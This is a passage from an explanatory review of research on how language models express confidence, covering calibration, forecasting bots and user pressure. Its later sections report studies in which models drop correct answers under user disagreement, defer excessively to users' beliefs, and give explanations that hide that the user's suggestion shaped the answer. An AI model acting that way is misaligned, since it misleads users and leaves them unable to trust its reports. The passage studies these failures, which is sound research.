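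The models also adapted poorly when the ends of the scale moved. In one prompt, 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, so an answer of 95 should have meant (95 − 60)/40, or 87.5%. But the models' answers clustered even closer to the top of the scale, and their confidence became less informative. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's answers were clearly out of range. A model that was converting a settled internal estimate into the prompt's units should not have this much trouble.

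*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested score ranges for models that grade other models' writing and found that the best range depended on the model and the dataset, so it isn't safe to conclude that everyone should use a 0–20 scale.

### Does the mean improve on the printed number?

When a model prints 100, the mean of its number-token distribution must be below 100 unless the model was certain to print 100. Likewise, when it prints 0, the mean must be above 0 unless it was certain to print 0. A mean less extreme than the printed number at the ends of the scale is therefore a result of arithmetic, not evidence of a moderate belief inside the network. The mean is more useful than the printed number only if it predicts outcomes better.

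Merdjanovska and colleagues tested it this way on Qwen3-32B. The table gives averages over their four classification datasets. AUARC is selective accuracy averaged over all cut-offs, as in Tian and colleagues' test.

| Source of the confidence | AUARC | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed number | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 |
| Mean, weighting digits by token probability | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 |
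| Average of four printed numbers | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 |
| Token probability of the chosen label | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 |

The weighted mean improved selective accuracy by 2.3 points and matched the average of four replies with about a quarter of the compute. On SST-2 it took 630 different values instead of eight, which matters to someone who needs a particular error rate. With the printed numbers, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next threshold rejected 39.7%. With the weighted mean, a user could reach 98% by rejecting 28.1%.

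Much of the benefit therefore came from filling the gaps between thresholds. The AUROC, which counts ties as half, rose by less than 0.01. The AUARC depends on how the curve is drawn across the gaps. If it runs straight from one threshold to the next, as in much published code, the printed numbers score 0.758, higher than the weighted mean. Merdjanovska and colleagues reject straight-line interpolation because a user can't choose a threshold that doesn't exist.

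The ECE result bears more directly on the claim about polarisation. If Qwen's printed numbers had been exaggerated versions of well-calibrated averages, using the averages instead should have reduced the error considerably, but it fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. The averages were finer-grained than the printed numbers but just as overconfident. Another model might behave differently, and the shortcut for two-digit numbers adds some error.

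The evidence is more favourable when models rate the quality of text. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score pairs of answers from 1 to 9 and checked the scores against people's preferences. The mean of the score distribution was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied in 17% of pairs on RewardBench, and in those pairs the means still identified the preferred answer 72% of the time. JudgeMoE also found that such weighted scores usually did better. So a number-token distribution can contain information that the printed number loses. But a quality score has no true value to check the mean against, and picking the better of two answers needs only a good ranking.

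Whether the mean counts as the model's belief depends on what the spread represents. If a forecaster gives 0.45 credence to the view that the chance is 95%, 0.25 to the view that it is 90%, and so on, probability theory requires their overall forecast to equal the mean. But the token probabilities are the chances that the model writes each number, and they may be split between 90 and 95 because both are common ways to express "quite sure".

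The example with 100 and 0 shows how an average can mislead. Suppose a model is asked whether a claim is true and answers "no". It might write 100 as the probability that its answer is correct, or 0 as the probability that the claim is true. The model is certain in both cases, and only the meaning of the confidence field is unclear. The model's information therefore doesn't support the mean of 62 under either reading.

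Another approach is to have the model write out the distribution. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a photo caption, a statement about the scene and sometimes a further fact, and asked how likely the statement was. In 15 combinations of model and settings, including some with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a single stated probability was more often 5% or lower, or 95% or higher, than the weighted average of five estimates was. The difference in frequency ranged from 6.5 to 39 percentage points.

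Averaging could correct polarisation or just add hedging. The dataset records whether each new fact should raise or lower the probability but not by how much, so it can't show which numbers were better. The averages sometimes responded less to the new facts, by as much as 13.7 points, although in other cases there was almost no loss. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the weighted average responded less than the estimate the model gave the most weight, so some of the average's apparent steadiness is reduced sensitivity to evidence.

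Repeated sampling doesn't always reveal hidden intermediate probabilities either. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared models with at least 25 people on each of 210 everyday inferences. The models agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but not about the uncertain cases, and a model's repeated answers almost never varied as much as the answers from different people.

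### When the token distribution is sharper than the truth

The correct probabilities for a fair die are known exactly, and the printed number is often more accurate than the token probabilities. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of measuring a model's beliefs about such cases. For the "Stated Answer", they asked a multiple-choice question, such as the probability of rolling a 2. For the "Revealed Belief", they gave the model a text that described a fair die and broke off after "The die lands on face", then read the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

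In simple cases, the larger models nearly always chose the correct probability. But their continuations favoured some faces of a die, usually 1. Across the base models, the largest error on any one face of a single die averaged between 6 and 17 percentage points. If the text mentioned an earlier roll, which should make no difference, the error was between 13 and 41 points. The base models did at least as well as their instruction-tuned versions, and often better.

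The stated answers were sometimes worse than the continuations. When the text revealed that the roll was, for example, even and greater than two, the continuations mostly excluded the impossible faces. When asked directly, however, ten of the 11 instruction-tuned models listed chose the wrong probability at least 95% of the time. Each method revealed knowledge that the other didn't, so neither can be the standard for judging the other.

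These are old and mostly small models, but newer ones show the same mismatch more strongly. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to roll a six-sided die and reply with only the result. Both answered 4 in all ten attempts. GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, which fell only to 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair. For a coin, it gave "heads" a probability of at least 0.999. DeepSeek-Chat's probability for its die roll rose from 0.30 to 0.59 when the prompt mentioned fairness, moving further from the 1/6 of a fair die.

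GPT-4.1 probably didn't believe the die was loaded. Every face is an equally acceptable reply, so Wagner and Abend's distinction between a best reply and a belief applies here too. Incidental features of the prompt can determine which reply the model picks. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini often picked the first of two outcomes mentioned in the prompt, even when the prompt implied that the other was more likely, while Llama 3.1 8B tended to pick the second.

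These experiments measured the probabilities that models assign to outcomes rather than to confidence numbers, so they don't show that number-token distributions are sharp. But they are counterexamples to the general rule that a model's uncertainty is more visible in its tokens than in its statements. For example, if a model states a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin but writes "heads" every time, only its token distribution is polarised, not its stated probability.

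### Reasoning that settles the number in advance

When a model reasons in writing first, it may settle on a number before it reaches the confidence field, where a program reads the distribution. If the reasoning ends with "so about 90% likely", the probability of "90" in that field will be close to 1, however unsure the model was at the start. In a scoring experiment by Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 after a brief explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the distribution's mean, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons.

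A narrow distribution doesn't have to centre on an extreme value, however. Jhang read the token probabilities of two OpenAI models that had reasoned before giving a single estimate. The entropy of the first number token, which measures how spread out its distribution is, averaged 0.90 bits in one model and 0.68 in the other, excluding numbers the model had merely copied. An even choice between two numbers has an entropy of 1 bit, so these distributions were narrow on average. Yet extreme values were less common after reasoning than without it, at 9% and 11% compared with 13% and 18%.

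For a model that reasons, the full distribution of printed numbers is an average over all the lines of reasoning it might have written:

P(v) = Σ P(r) · P(v | r)

P(v | r) is the probability that a model prints the number v after a line of reasoning r. Suppose 62% of the model's lines of reasoning conclude that a trial will finish and lead to "100", while the rest conclude that it will stop early and lead to "0". A program that reads the token probabilities after any one of these lines will find that P(v | r) is close to 1 for a single number. The 62/38 split appears only when the model reasons again from the start.

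DeepSeek's jumps between 0 and 100 in the cancer-trial study fit this pattern, although Fezzi's data don't show the token probabilities. If that is what happened, the token probabilities beneath a single printed 100 would have revealed almost no doubt, and a user would have had to generate several complete replies to find it. On the 43% of trials where all six forecasts were identical, even several replies would not have revealed any doubt.

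## Forecasting records and cautious wording

When models answer exam and trivia questions, the probabilities they state are mostly too high. Builders of forecasting systems often complain of the opposite, that models stay too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this claim.

Alur and colleagues' system runs ten agents built on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each agent searches the news and estimates the chance of a future event, and the system combines the estimates. Before any correction, the forecasts clustered away from 0 and 1. Alur and colleagues concluded that language models hedge, so that an event with a true probability of 0.85 might get a forecast of 0.6. They think this hedging probably comes from RLHF.

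### Two trimmed forecasts

In one written explanation, o3 forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. The record had stood for 14 years. From this, o3 calculated a 0.13% chance that it would fall in any given week, or roughly 0.6% over the month. But swimmers break records disproportionately at major meets, and the Paris Olympics were about to begin. o3 then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge" against small unknowns.

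The other question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, which it had done about 61% of the time. o3 first gave a probability of 62%, then lowered it to 60%, citing the Federal Reserve, thin summer trading and political news.

Both events happened, so the trims increased the squared errors by 0.0005 and 0.016. These changes are tiny compared with a fall from 0.85 to 0.6, and in the bond case o3's output included ordinary reasons for doubt. A formula for undoing hedging improved the system's score, which is better evidence of hedging.

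### Stretching the forecasts

The formula is a simple form of Platt scaling, which fits a line between stated log-odds and outcomes. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of each combined forecast by √3, or about 1.73:

p → sigmoid(√3 · logit p)

Here logit p is the log-odds of p, and the sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability. This is equivalent to raising the odds to the power √3. A forecast of 0.60 has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 2.02 to 1, or 0.67. A forecast of 0.85 has odds of 5.67 to 1, which become about 20 to 1, or 0.95.

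| Forecast | Log-odds × √3 | Log-odds × 2.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.9996 |

Alur and colleagues tested this on a July 2024 question set from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and stretching the average away from 0.5 improved it further, to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8. Stretching well-calibrated averages should have made the score worse, so these averages were too close to 0.5.

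The example of 0.85 and 0.6 overstates how close they were, though. Getting from 0.6 back to 0.85 means multiplying the log-odds by 4.3, while the multiplier that worked best for this system was 2.27. Alur and colleagues used √3 instead, to avoid fitting the formula too closely to one benchmark. The best multiplier also seems to depend on the questions. When they fitted the formula to an older set of questions and applied it to the new ones, the score improved only to 0.1104, a little over half the gain.

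### Human forecasters need stretching too

Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The multiplier that worked best for them was 1.72, close to √3. Since superforecasters are human, a forecast that improves when stretched isn't necessarily a product of RLHF.

One reason is that each forecaster has only some of the available information. Suppose two people start from even odds and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that favours an event by 4 to 1. Both correctly state 0.80, so their average is also 0.80, but anyone who had both pieces of evidence would state 0.94. Doubling the log-odds of the average gives 0.94, even though neither person hedged. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed the √3 in 2022 for combining the forecasts of several experts, not for correcting language models.

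Averaging probabilities also pulls the combined forecast toward 0.5. The average of 0.99 and 0.60 is about 0.80, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.92. Both effects apply to the AIA Forecaster, whose ten agents search separately and sometimes find different information, and to the superforecasters, because Alur and colleagues used their median forecast on each question.

That leaves the difference between 2.27 and 1.72 to explain. At a forecast of 0.60, these multipliers give 0.72 and 0.67. The difference could come from extra hedging by o3 or from leaked information. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed events from after the forecast date. An agent that gives a leaked answer too little weight will forecast on the correct side of 50% but too close to it, so a larger multiplier will appear to fit its forecasts.

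To show that RLHF makes forecasts more cautious, researchers would need to compare single forecasts from the same model before and after preference training. The direct evidence on reward models suggests the opposite effect, since those that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher rewards to responses with high confidence scores.

### An audit of one agent's worst calls

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, a 2026 post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes a different kind of caution. Expert forecasters had audited 130 of the worst forecasts that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 made on the company's benchmark. The questions were about past events, and agents had to research them in a frozen collection of documents.

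One question, set in October 2025, was whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's mayoral election. The agent found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million voters, and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries. This gave 1.34 million ballots, just above the threshold. The agent then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance. Turnout was over 2 million. FutureSearch thinks the agent "chickened out" of a conclusion it had worked out correctly.

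The agent had reason for doubt, since its estimate was only 3% above the threshold and the eventual turnout shows that the historical ratio was a poor guide. If we assume that such ratios are typically off by 20% in either direction, the calculation gives a probability of about 56%. But doubt about the ratio can't explain an answer of 25%, because it should have moved the forecast toward 50%, not past it.

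The error here is a lean toward "no", rather than hedging in the sense of staying too close to 50%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 would have turned the 25% into 13% and made the forecast worse. It would also have worsened two other forecasts, in which the agent gave an 8% chance to a UN ceasefire resolution and a 10% chance to direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, since both happened. FutureSearch compares the pattern to an old forecasting adage, "things don't happen". Correcting a lean toward "no" means raising every forecast instead of moving each one further from 50%.

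Cases picked from an agent's worst calls can't show how common either fault is. The selection makes even a perfectly calibrated agent look bad, because its forecasts of 0.25 reach the auditors mainly when the event happens. The auditors also know the outcome, so they can easily find the argument that the agent should have believed. Genuine hedging would hardly show up in such a list, because a forecast of 0.60 for an event that happens has a squared error of only 0.16, compared with 0.56 for a forecast of 0.25.

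The audit also found overconfidence. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but the peso lost only about 5%. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, the paper on the benchmark, lists misjudging the incentives of political and business leaders among the main failures of frontier agents. The benchmark has 1,417 questions, so fitting a line to the log-odds of all the agent's forecasts would show whether the agent was too cautious overall.

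### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares forecasting bots that run on language models with a team of ten professional forecasters. *Can AI outpredict humans?* compares the median forecasts of nine top bots with those of the professionals on 113 questions from the third quarter of 2024. The professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%.

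This may reflect limited knowledge rather than hedging, since a forecaster who knows less should stay closer to the middle. The bots did seem to know less than the professionals. Their average forecast was 21 percentage points higher on questions that resolved "yes" than on those that resolved "no", compared with 36 points for the professionals.

The bots' calibration curve also had the wrong shape for hedging. If forecasts are too close to the middle, events given a low probability happen less often than stated and events given a high probability happen more often. The bots' forecasts were instead too high across most of the scale. When they said 29%, the event happened 12% of the time, and on their five worst questions relative to the professionals they said 70% to 75% and the answer was "no". Stretching would have helped with the 29% forecasts but turned a 72% into an 84%. The main fault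 was a lean toward "yes", the opposite of what FutureSearch found in Opus 4.6. (With 113 questions, each point on the curve rests on only about 23 of them.)

The bots have since nearly caught up. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each tournament:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
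| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, and −0.3 means 0.3% lower. The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark, although the human forecasts there date from 2024.

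Hedging lowers the expected score under this rule, so a near-tie limits how much hedging there can be. If both teams have information that supports 85%, but the bots state 73%, which stretching by √3 would return to 85%, the bots lose about 4 points per question on average. Hedging that much on many questions would be hard to reconcile with a score of −0.3, unless the professionals also hedged or the bots had better information. Milder hedging remains possible because these averages are uncertain by several points. In spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

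The near-tie is also a result about whole systems, not about the number a model states when simply asked. Bot makers usually combine many forecasts, and some adjust the result. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, bot makers disagree about whether stretching helps, and their advice to one another includes ways to avoid overconfidence. Metaculus also prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, so a low number from one of them may partly reflect the prompt.

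### Football and prediction markets

Hedging did not appear in the forecasts collected for the 2026 World Cup. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, give probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in all 104 matches before they were played. If hedging were a general effect of RLHF, it should appear in most forecasting records.

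Schröder and colleagues averaged the seven models' probabilities and compared them with the results. Outcomes happened roughly as often as the average forecasts implied. For example, those forecast at 60% happened roughly 60% of the time. Some ranges deviated, but not consistently in one direction. Averaging usually pulls forecasts toward the middle, but it can't have done so much here because the models' probabilities were nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.94. Forecasting two hours before kick-off with web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro was as accurate as the bookmakers, scoring 0.497 to their 0.498 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

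Each model also rated its overall confidence in its forecast from 0 to 1. Schröder and colleagues didn't treat this rating as a probability, but it was informative. The model's top-ranked outcome occurred in 50% of the forecasts with the lowest relative confidence and 73% of those with the highest.

Football isn't an ideal test of hedging, because few matches are near-certain and a model that avoids extreme probabilities loses little. Averaging over seven models can also hide one model's caution if another exaggerates. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four agents on the same tournament and found that they predicted similar results but differed sharply in calibration.

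Other forecasting records show overconfidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel of 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Frontier models in that study were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than someone who always forecast the base rate. In the cancer-trial study, one model answered 0 or 100 most of the time. The direction of the error depends on the model, the questions and the system around the model, so not all models' forecasts need stretching as the AIA Forecaster's do.

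### Do cautious words track uncertainty?

Most people who use a chat model never ask for its confidence as a number. They judge how sure it is from phrases such as "I think" or "it's likely that". Early evidence indicated that models used these phrases too rarely. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compared how decisive a model's answers sounded with how consistently it gave them when asked again. The tuned models of the time mostly sounded decisive even when their answers changed from one sample to the next. Prompting them to express doubt produced more cautious phrases, but these were only weakly related to which answers were inconsistent.

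Consistency is as imperfect a standard for verbal confidence as it is for numerical confidence, but it's hard to defend a model that sounds certain in every sample when its answers contradict each other.

A mismatch of this kind could arise because the model lacks a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, or because it has one but expresses it in the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) studied only the choice of words, by supplying the probabilities to the models. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as a flood or an allergic reaction. They asked for one phrase describing how likely the event was, on a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another describing how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

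GPT-5.4 chose likelihood phrases well. The probabilities that experts attach to its phrases differed from the true ones by 0.08 on average. Most of the other eight models, which were mainly small, were off by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine overstated how likely events were on average, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 0.01. This pattern is neither hedging nor polarisation, since polarised wording would make unlikely events sound even less likely.

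The certainty phrases look much more like hedging. No model used all seven, and all kept to moderate choices such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 out of 1 on a measure of whether its stronger phrases went with more precise predictions. It didn't help to give the models the two summary figures instead of having them work these out from the 100 estimates. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty putting the numbers into words.

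But the test may have made moderate phrases look worse than they were. When the simulated risk was 50%, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in the least precise condition and just under 2 in the most precise. A careful person might call both "somewhat certain" and would be unlikely to call the first "completely uncertain". The measure also penalised models for leaving phrases unused. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the phrases with the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

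The models' moderate wording doesn't seem to be appropriate restraint about serious risks. If it were, the models should have behaved differently when discussing cancer than when discussing restaurant recommendations, but their calibration didn't change consistently with the stakes.

### Do words and numbers err in the same direction?

The evidence so far doesn't show that they do. On factual questions, models have tended toward overconfidence in both numbers and wording, with too many stated probabilities near 100% and too few cautious phrases. The AIA Forecaster's probabilities were too close to 50%, but Alur and colleagues didn't test its wording. In the risk-communication study, the same model could be accurate with one set of phrases and noncommittal with another, and none of those phrases described the model's own beliefs.

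A model's verbal and numerical statements of confidence probably draw on some of the same information. When Li and colleagues trained Llama to state better percentages, its choices between "high", "medium" and "low" confidence also improved. But the improvement was in discrimination, not calibration, so it doesn't show that the words and numbers erred in the same direction.

A direct test would have a model answer the same questions twice, once with a percentage and once in ordinary prose, and ask readers what probability they took from the prose. The result would depend partly on the readers, because people attach very different probabilities to the same phrase, and partly on how finely the phrases divide the scale. GPT-5.4 had seven likelihood phrases for the ten probabilities in the study, so some probabilities had to share a phrase. If a model writes "likely" for everything from 60% to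 90%, a reader who takes the word to mean 75% will find the model overconfident about some events and too cautious about others.

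## Experiments on user pressure and sycophancy

When a model assigns a claim 80% probability and the user disagrees, the model may lower that probability. Some of the drop is reasonable, because users are often right. Sycophancy is the drop beyond what the user's opinion justifies, so measuring it requires an estimate of how strong that opinion is as evidence.

### What a user's disagreement is worth

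Suppose a model gives its answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.80, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions disagrees. This user had a 30% chance of disagreeing if the answer is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong. The disagreement therefore multiplies the model's odds of 4 to 1 by 0.3/0.7, reducing them to 1.71 to 1, or a probability of about 0.63.

A model that stays at 0.80 ignores the evidence, while one that drops to 0.35 overreacts. In log-odds, the second model should have moved from 1.39 to 0.54 but went to −0.62, an excess shift of 1.16. A drop to 0.35 would have been correct if the user were right 88% of the time.

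If the same user had agreed, the probability should have risen to 0.90. These figures hold only if the user and the model make mistakes independently. If both got the answer from the same website, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

### Advice of known reliability

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested models in a situation very close to user pressure, except that the advice supposedly came from another language model. They asked the model two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then told it the adviser's answer and the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. In some trials the model could see its own first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, rescaled to match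 accuracy.

When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence, on average, 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted. In the example above, that would lower its confidence from 0.80 to about 0.36. Supporting advice raised its confidence by only 1.1 times the warranted amount.

Gemma overreacted most clearly to the adviser with 50% accuracy. On a two-option question, that adviser is no better than a coin toss, so its advice shouldn't change anything. But Gemma changed its answer more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 0.77. With a 70% adviser, Gemma should change its answer under Bayes' rule only when its initial confidence is below 0.70, but it usually changed unless its confidence was above about 0.96.

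Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice in 39% of trials when its first answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. With the answer visible and no advice given, its confidence was 0.21 too high. This effect resembles the bias toward a model's own answers that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, and it disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. When the prompt included both Gemma's own answer and opposing advice, overconfidence in the answer and overreaction to the advice largely offset each other, leaving confidence 0.09 too high. Testing only that condition would have missed most of the overreaction.

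Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made models too deferential, but they didn't test a model without RLHF. They also note that a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and Gemma hardly overreacted to agreement.

### A user's opinion and a stranger's

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) was the first study of how sycophancy affects models' uncertainty estimates. It simulated users who suggested an answer and sometimes added that they were about 20% or 80% sure of it. One task was to predict how an unfinished conversation would end. When every suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the four models tested fell by 21 to 45 percentage points.

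The users' stated certainty made little difference. One model, Mixtral, lost 36 points of accuracy when users said they were 80% sure and 35 points when they said they were 20% sure. When a question has only two possible answers, a user who is 20% sure of one gives the model a reason to choose the other.

The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings to probabilities with a formula fitted to known outcomes. The Brier score of these probabilities improved when users made suggestions, even when all the suggestions were wrong. The score can improve without the ratings becoming more informative. If bad suggestions lower a model's accuracy from 50% to 10%, its errors become easier to predict, and always forecasting the average accuracy improves the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09.

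Only 1.5% of the explanations that Sicilia and colleagues examined mentioned that the answer depended on the user's suggestion. Human readers didn't find the explanations significantly less convincing when a wrong suggestion had preceded them. Users therefore can't count on a model's explanation to reveal that their opinion influenced the answer.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to someone's opinion. They gave models some evidence and asked for the probability of an outcome, using three versions of the prompt. The neutral version contained no opinions. The third-party version added that a named person believed the outcome would happen, and the user version replaced the name with "I". The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular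 country.

The main measure was the change in log-odds between versions. A positive number means that the model moved toward the opinion.

| Model | Neutral to user | Neutral to third party | Third party to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
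| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

From a neutral 0.50, a user's belief would move the smallest Llama to 0.76 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.54. All six models shifted significantly more when the user held the belief than when the third party did. For GPT-4o mini, however, most of the shift occurred regardless of who held it.

The third party is an imperfect control. A model may also give too much weight to a stranger's opinion, in which case the last column understates the excess. Or the user may deserve more weight than a stranger, for example because they know the people in the conversation.

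### When pressure reduces the error

Atwell and colleagues separately measured whether the opinion made a model less rational. They asked each model how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence was if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives the posterior these answers imply. The Bayesian error is the root mean square gap between that posterior and the one the model stated. Calculating it doesn't require a known correct answer, so it also works for moral questions.

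Without any opinion in the prompt, this error was between 0.20 and 0.45. Adding the user's belief changed it by much less, ranging from an increase of 0.06 for the smallest Llama to a decrease of 0.03 for Mistral. In a version of the test that sampled each probability five times, adding the user's belief reduced GPT-4o mini's error from 0.25 to 0.16.

Pressure can reduce the error because the users in BASIL always believed that the outcome would happen. If a model's own answers imply 0.80 and it states 0.65, a user who pushes it up to 0.75 reduces the error. If it had stated 0.90, an upward push would have increased the error. When models moved toward the user, errors generally fell if the original number was too low and rose if it was too high. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as right for the wrong reason.

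This measure is also flawed as a test of sycophancy because the implied posterior leaves out the user's opinion. In the worked example, the implied posterior would stay at 0.80 after the user disagreed, so a rational 0.63 would count as an error of 0.17. Neither of BASIL's measures can show how much of a shift was excessive, because nothing in the prompt establishes how reliable the user is.

Training a model to treat users and third parties alike doesn't necessarily make it more independent. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama on its most coherent posteriors, using the same target in all three versions of the prompt. The extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but much of that drop came from the model deferring more to third parties, for whom the shift rose from −0.04 to 0.66.

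### Deference or evidence-weighing?

The GPT-4o mini result suggests that models may respond to almost any claim in the prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. They took MMLU-Pro exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, which they attributed to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, or a reference work such as a textbook.

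The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. The user still had more influence than an acquaintance with no credentials. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often than with the user, the opposite of what simple agreement with the user would predict.

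The researchers also described sources as having been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and models followed the more reliable ones more often. Following a source isn't always a mistake. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to its own answer and 0.1 to the source's on a ten-option question. If a mistaken source is equally likely to choose any of the nine wrong options, a 50% source multiplies the odds in favour of the option it endorses by 0.5/(0.5/9), or 9. This makes the source's option slightly more likely than the model's own. The multiplier is 81 for a 90% source and 2.25 for a 20% source, so even the least reliable source provides some evidence for its answer.

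The true multipliers in this experiment were probably lower, because the researchers picked wrong options that another model found plausible, and mistaken sources would tend to choose those too. The results therefore show that models rank sources sensibly, but not that they give each source the right weight.

A model that resists users may also resist good evidence. In a test where half the endorsed answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many corrections it should have accepted. Similarly, when Shapira, Cheng and Orgad disabled 1,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B, chosen for their role in sycophantic answers, the model deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

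### How far current models bend

These experiments on recent models counted changed answers, so they can miss smaller shifts in confidence. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured such shifts in ordinary prose replies in *Pander Score*. For 349 claims, they wrote prompts in which the user seemed to believe the claim, doubt it or have no firm view. Two other language models then read each reply and estimated the odds its writer would accept on the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's log-odds.

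In conversation, the scores of leading models ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7. If a model would rate a claim at 0.50 for a neutral user, and the user's belief in it rises from 20% to 80%, the model's rating rises from about 0.40 to 0.60 with a score of 28 and hardly changes with a score of 1.

All 18 models deferred more when the user gave them a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a sign that includes a dubious health statistic. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and GLM-5.2's to 70. Botas and colleagues included only tasks where getting the claim right seemed important, so a model could have done the work and corrected the statistic.

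The prompts avoided offering new evidence, and an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything about the claims that the model doesn't, so zero is a reasonable target, though not an exact one. The scores also depend on which model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash, so the ranking of models is more reliable than any single score.

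### The stated number and the estimate behind it

When a model's stated probability falls from 0.80 to 0.35, its estimate may have changed, or it may only be reporting a different number to the user. BASIL can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Atwell and colleagues explicitly treat stated probabilities as behaviour rather than as reports of an inner state.

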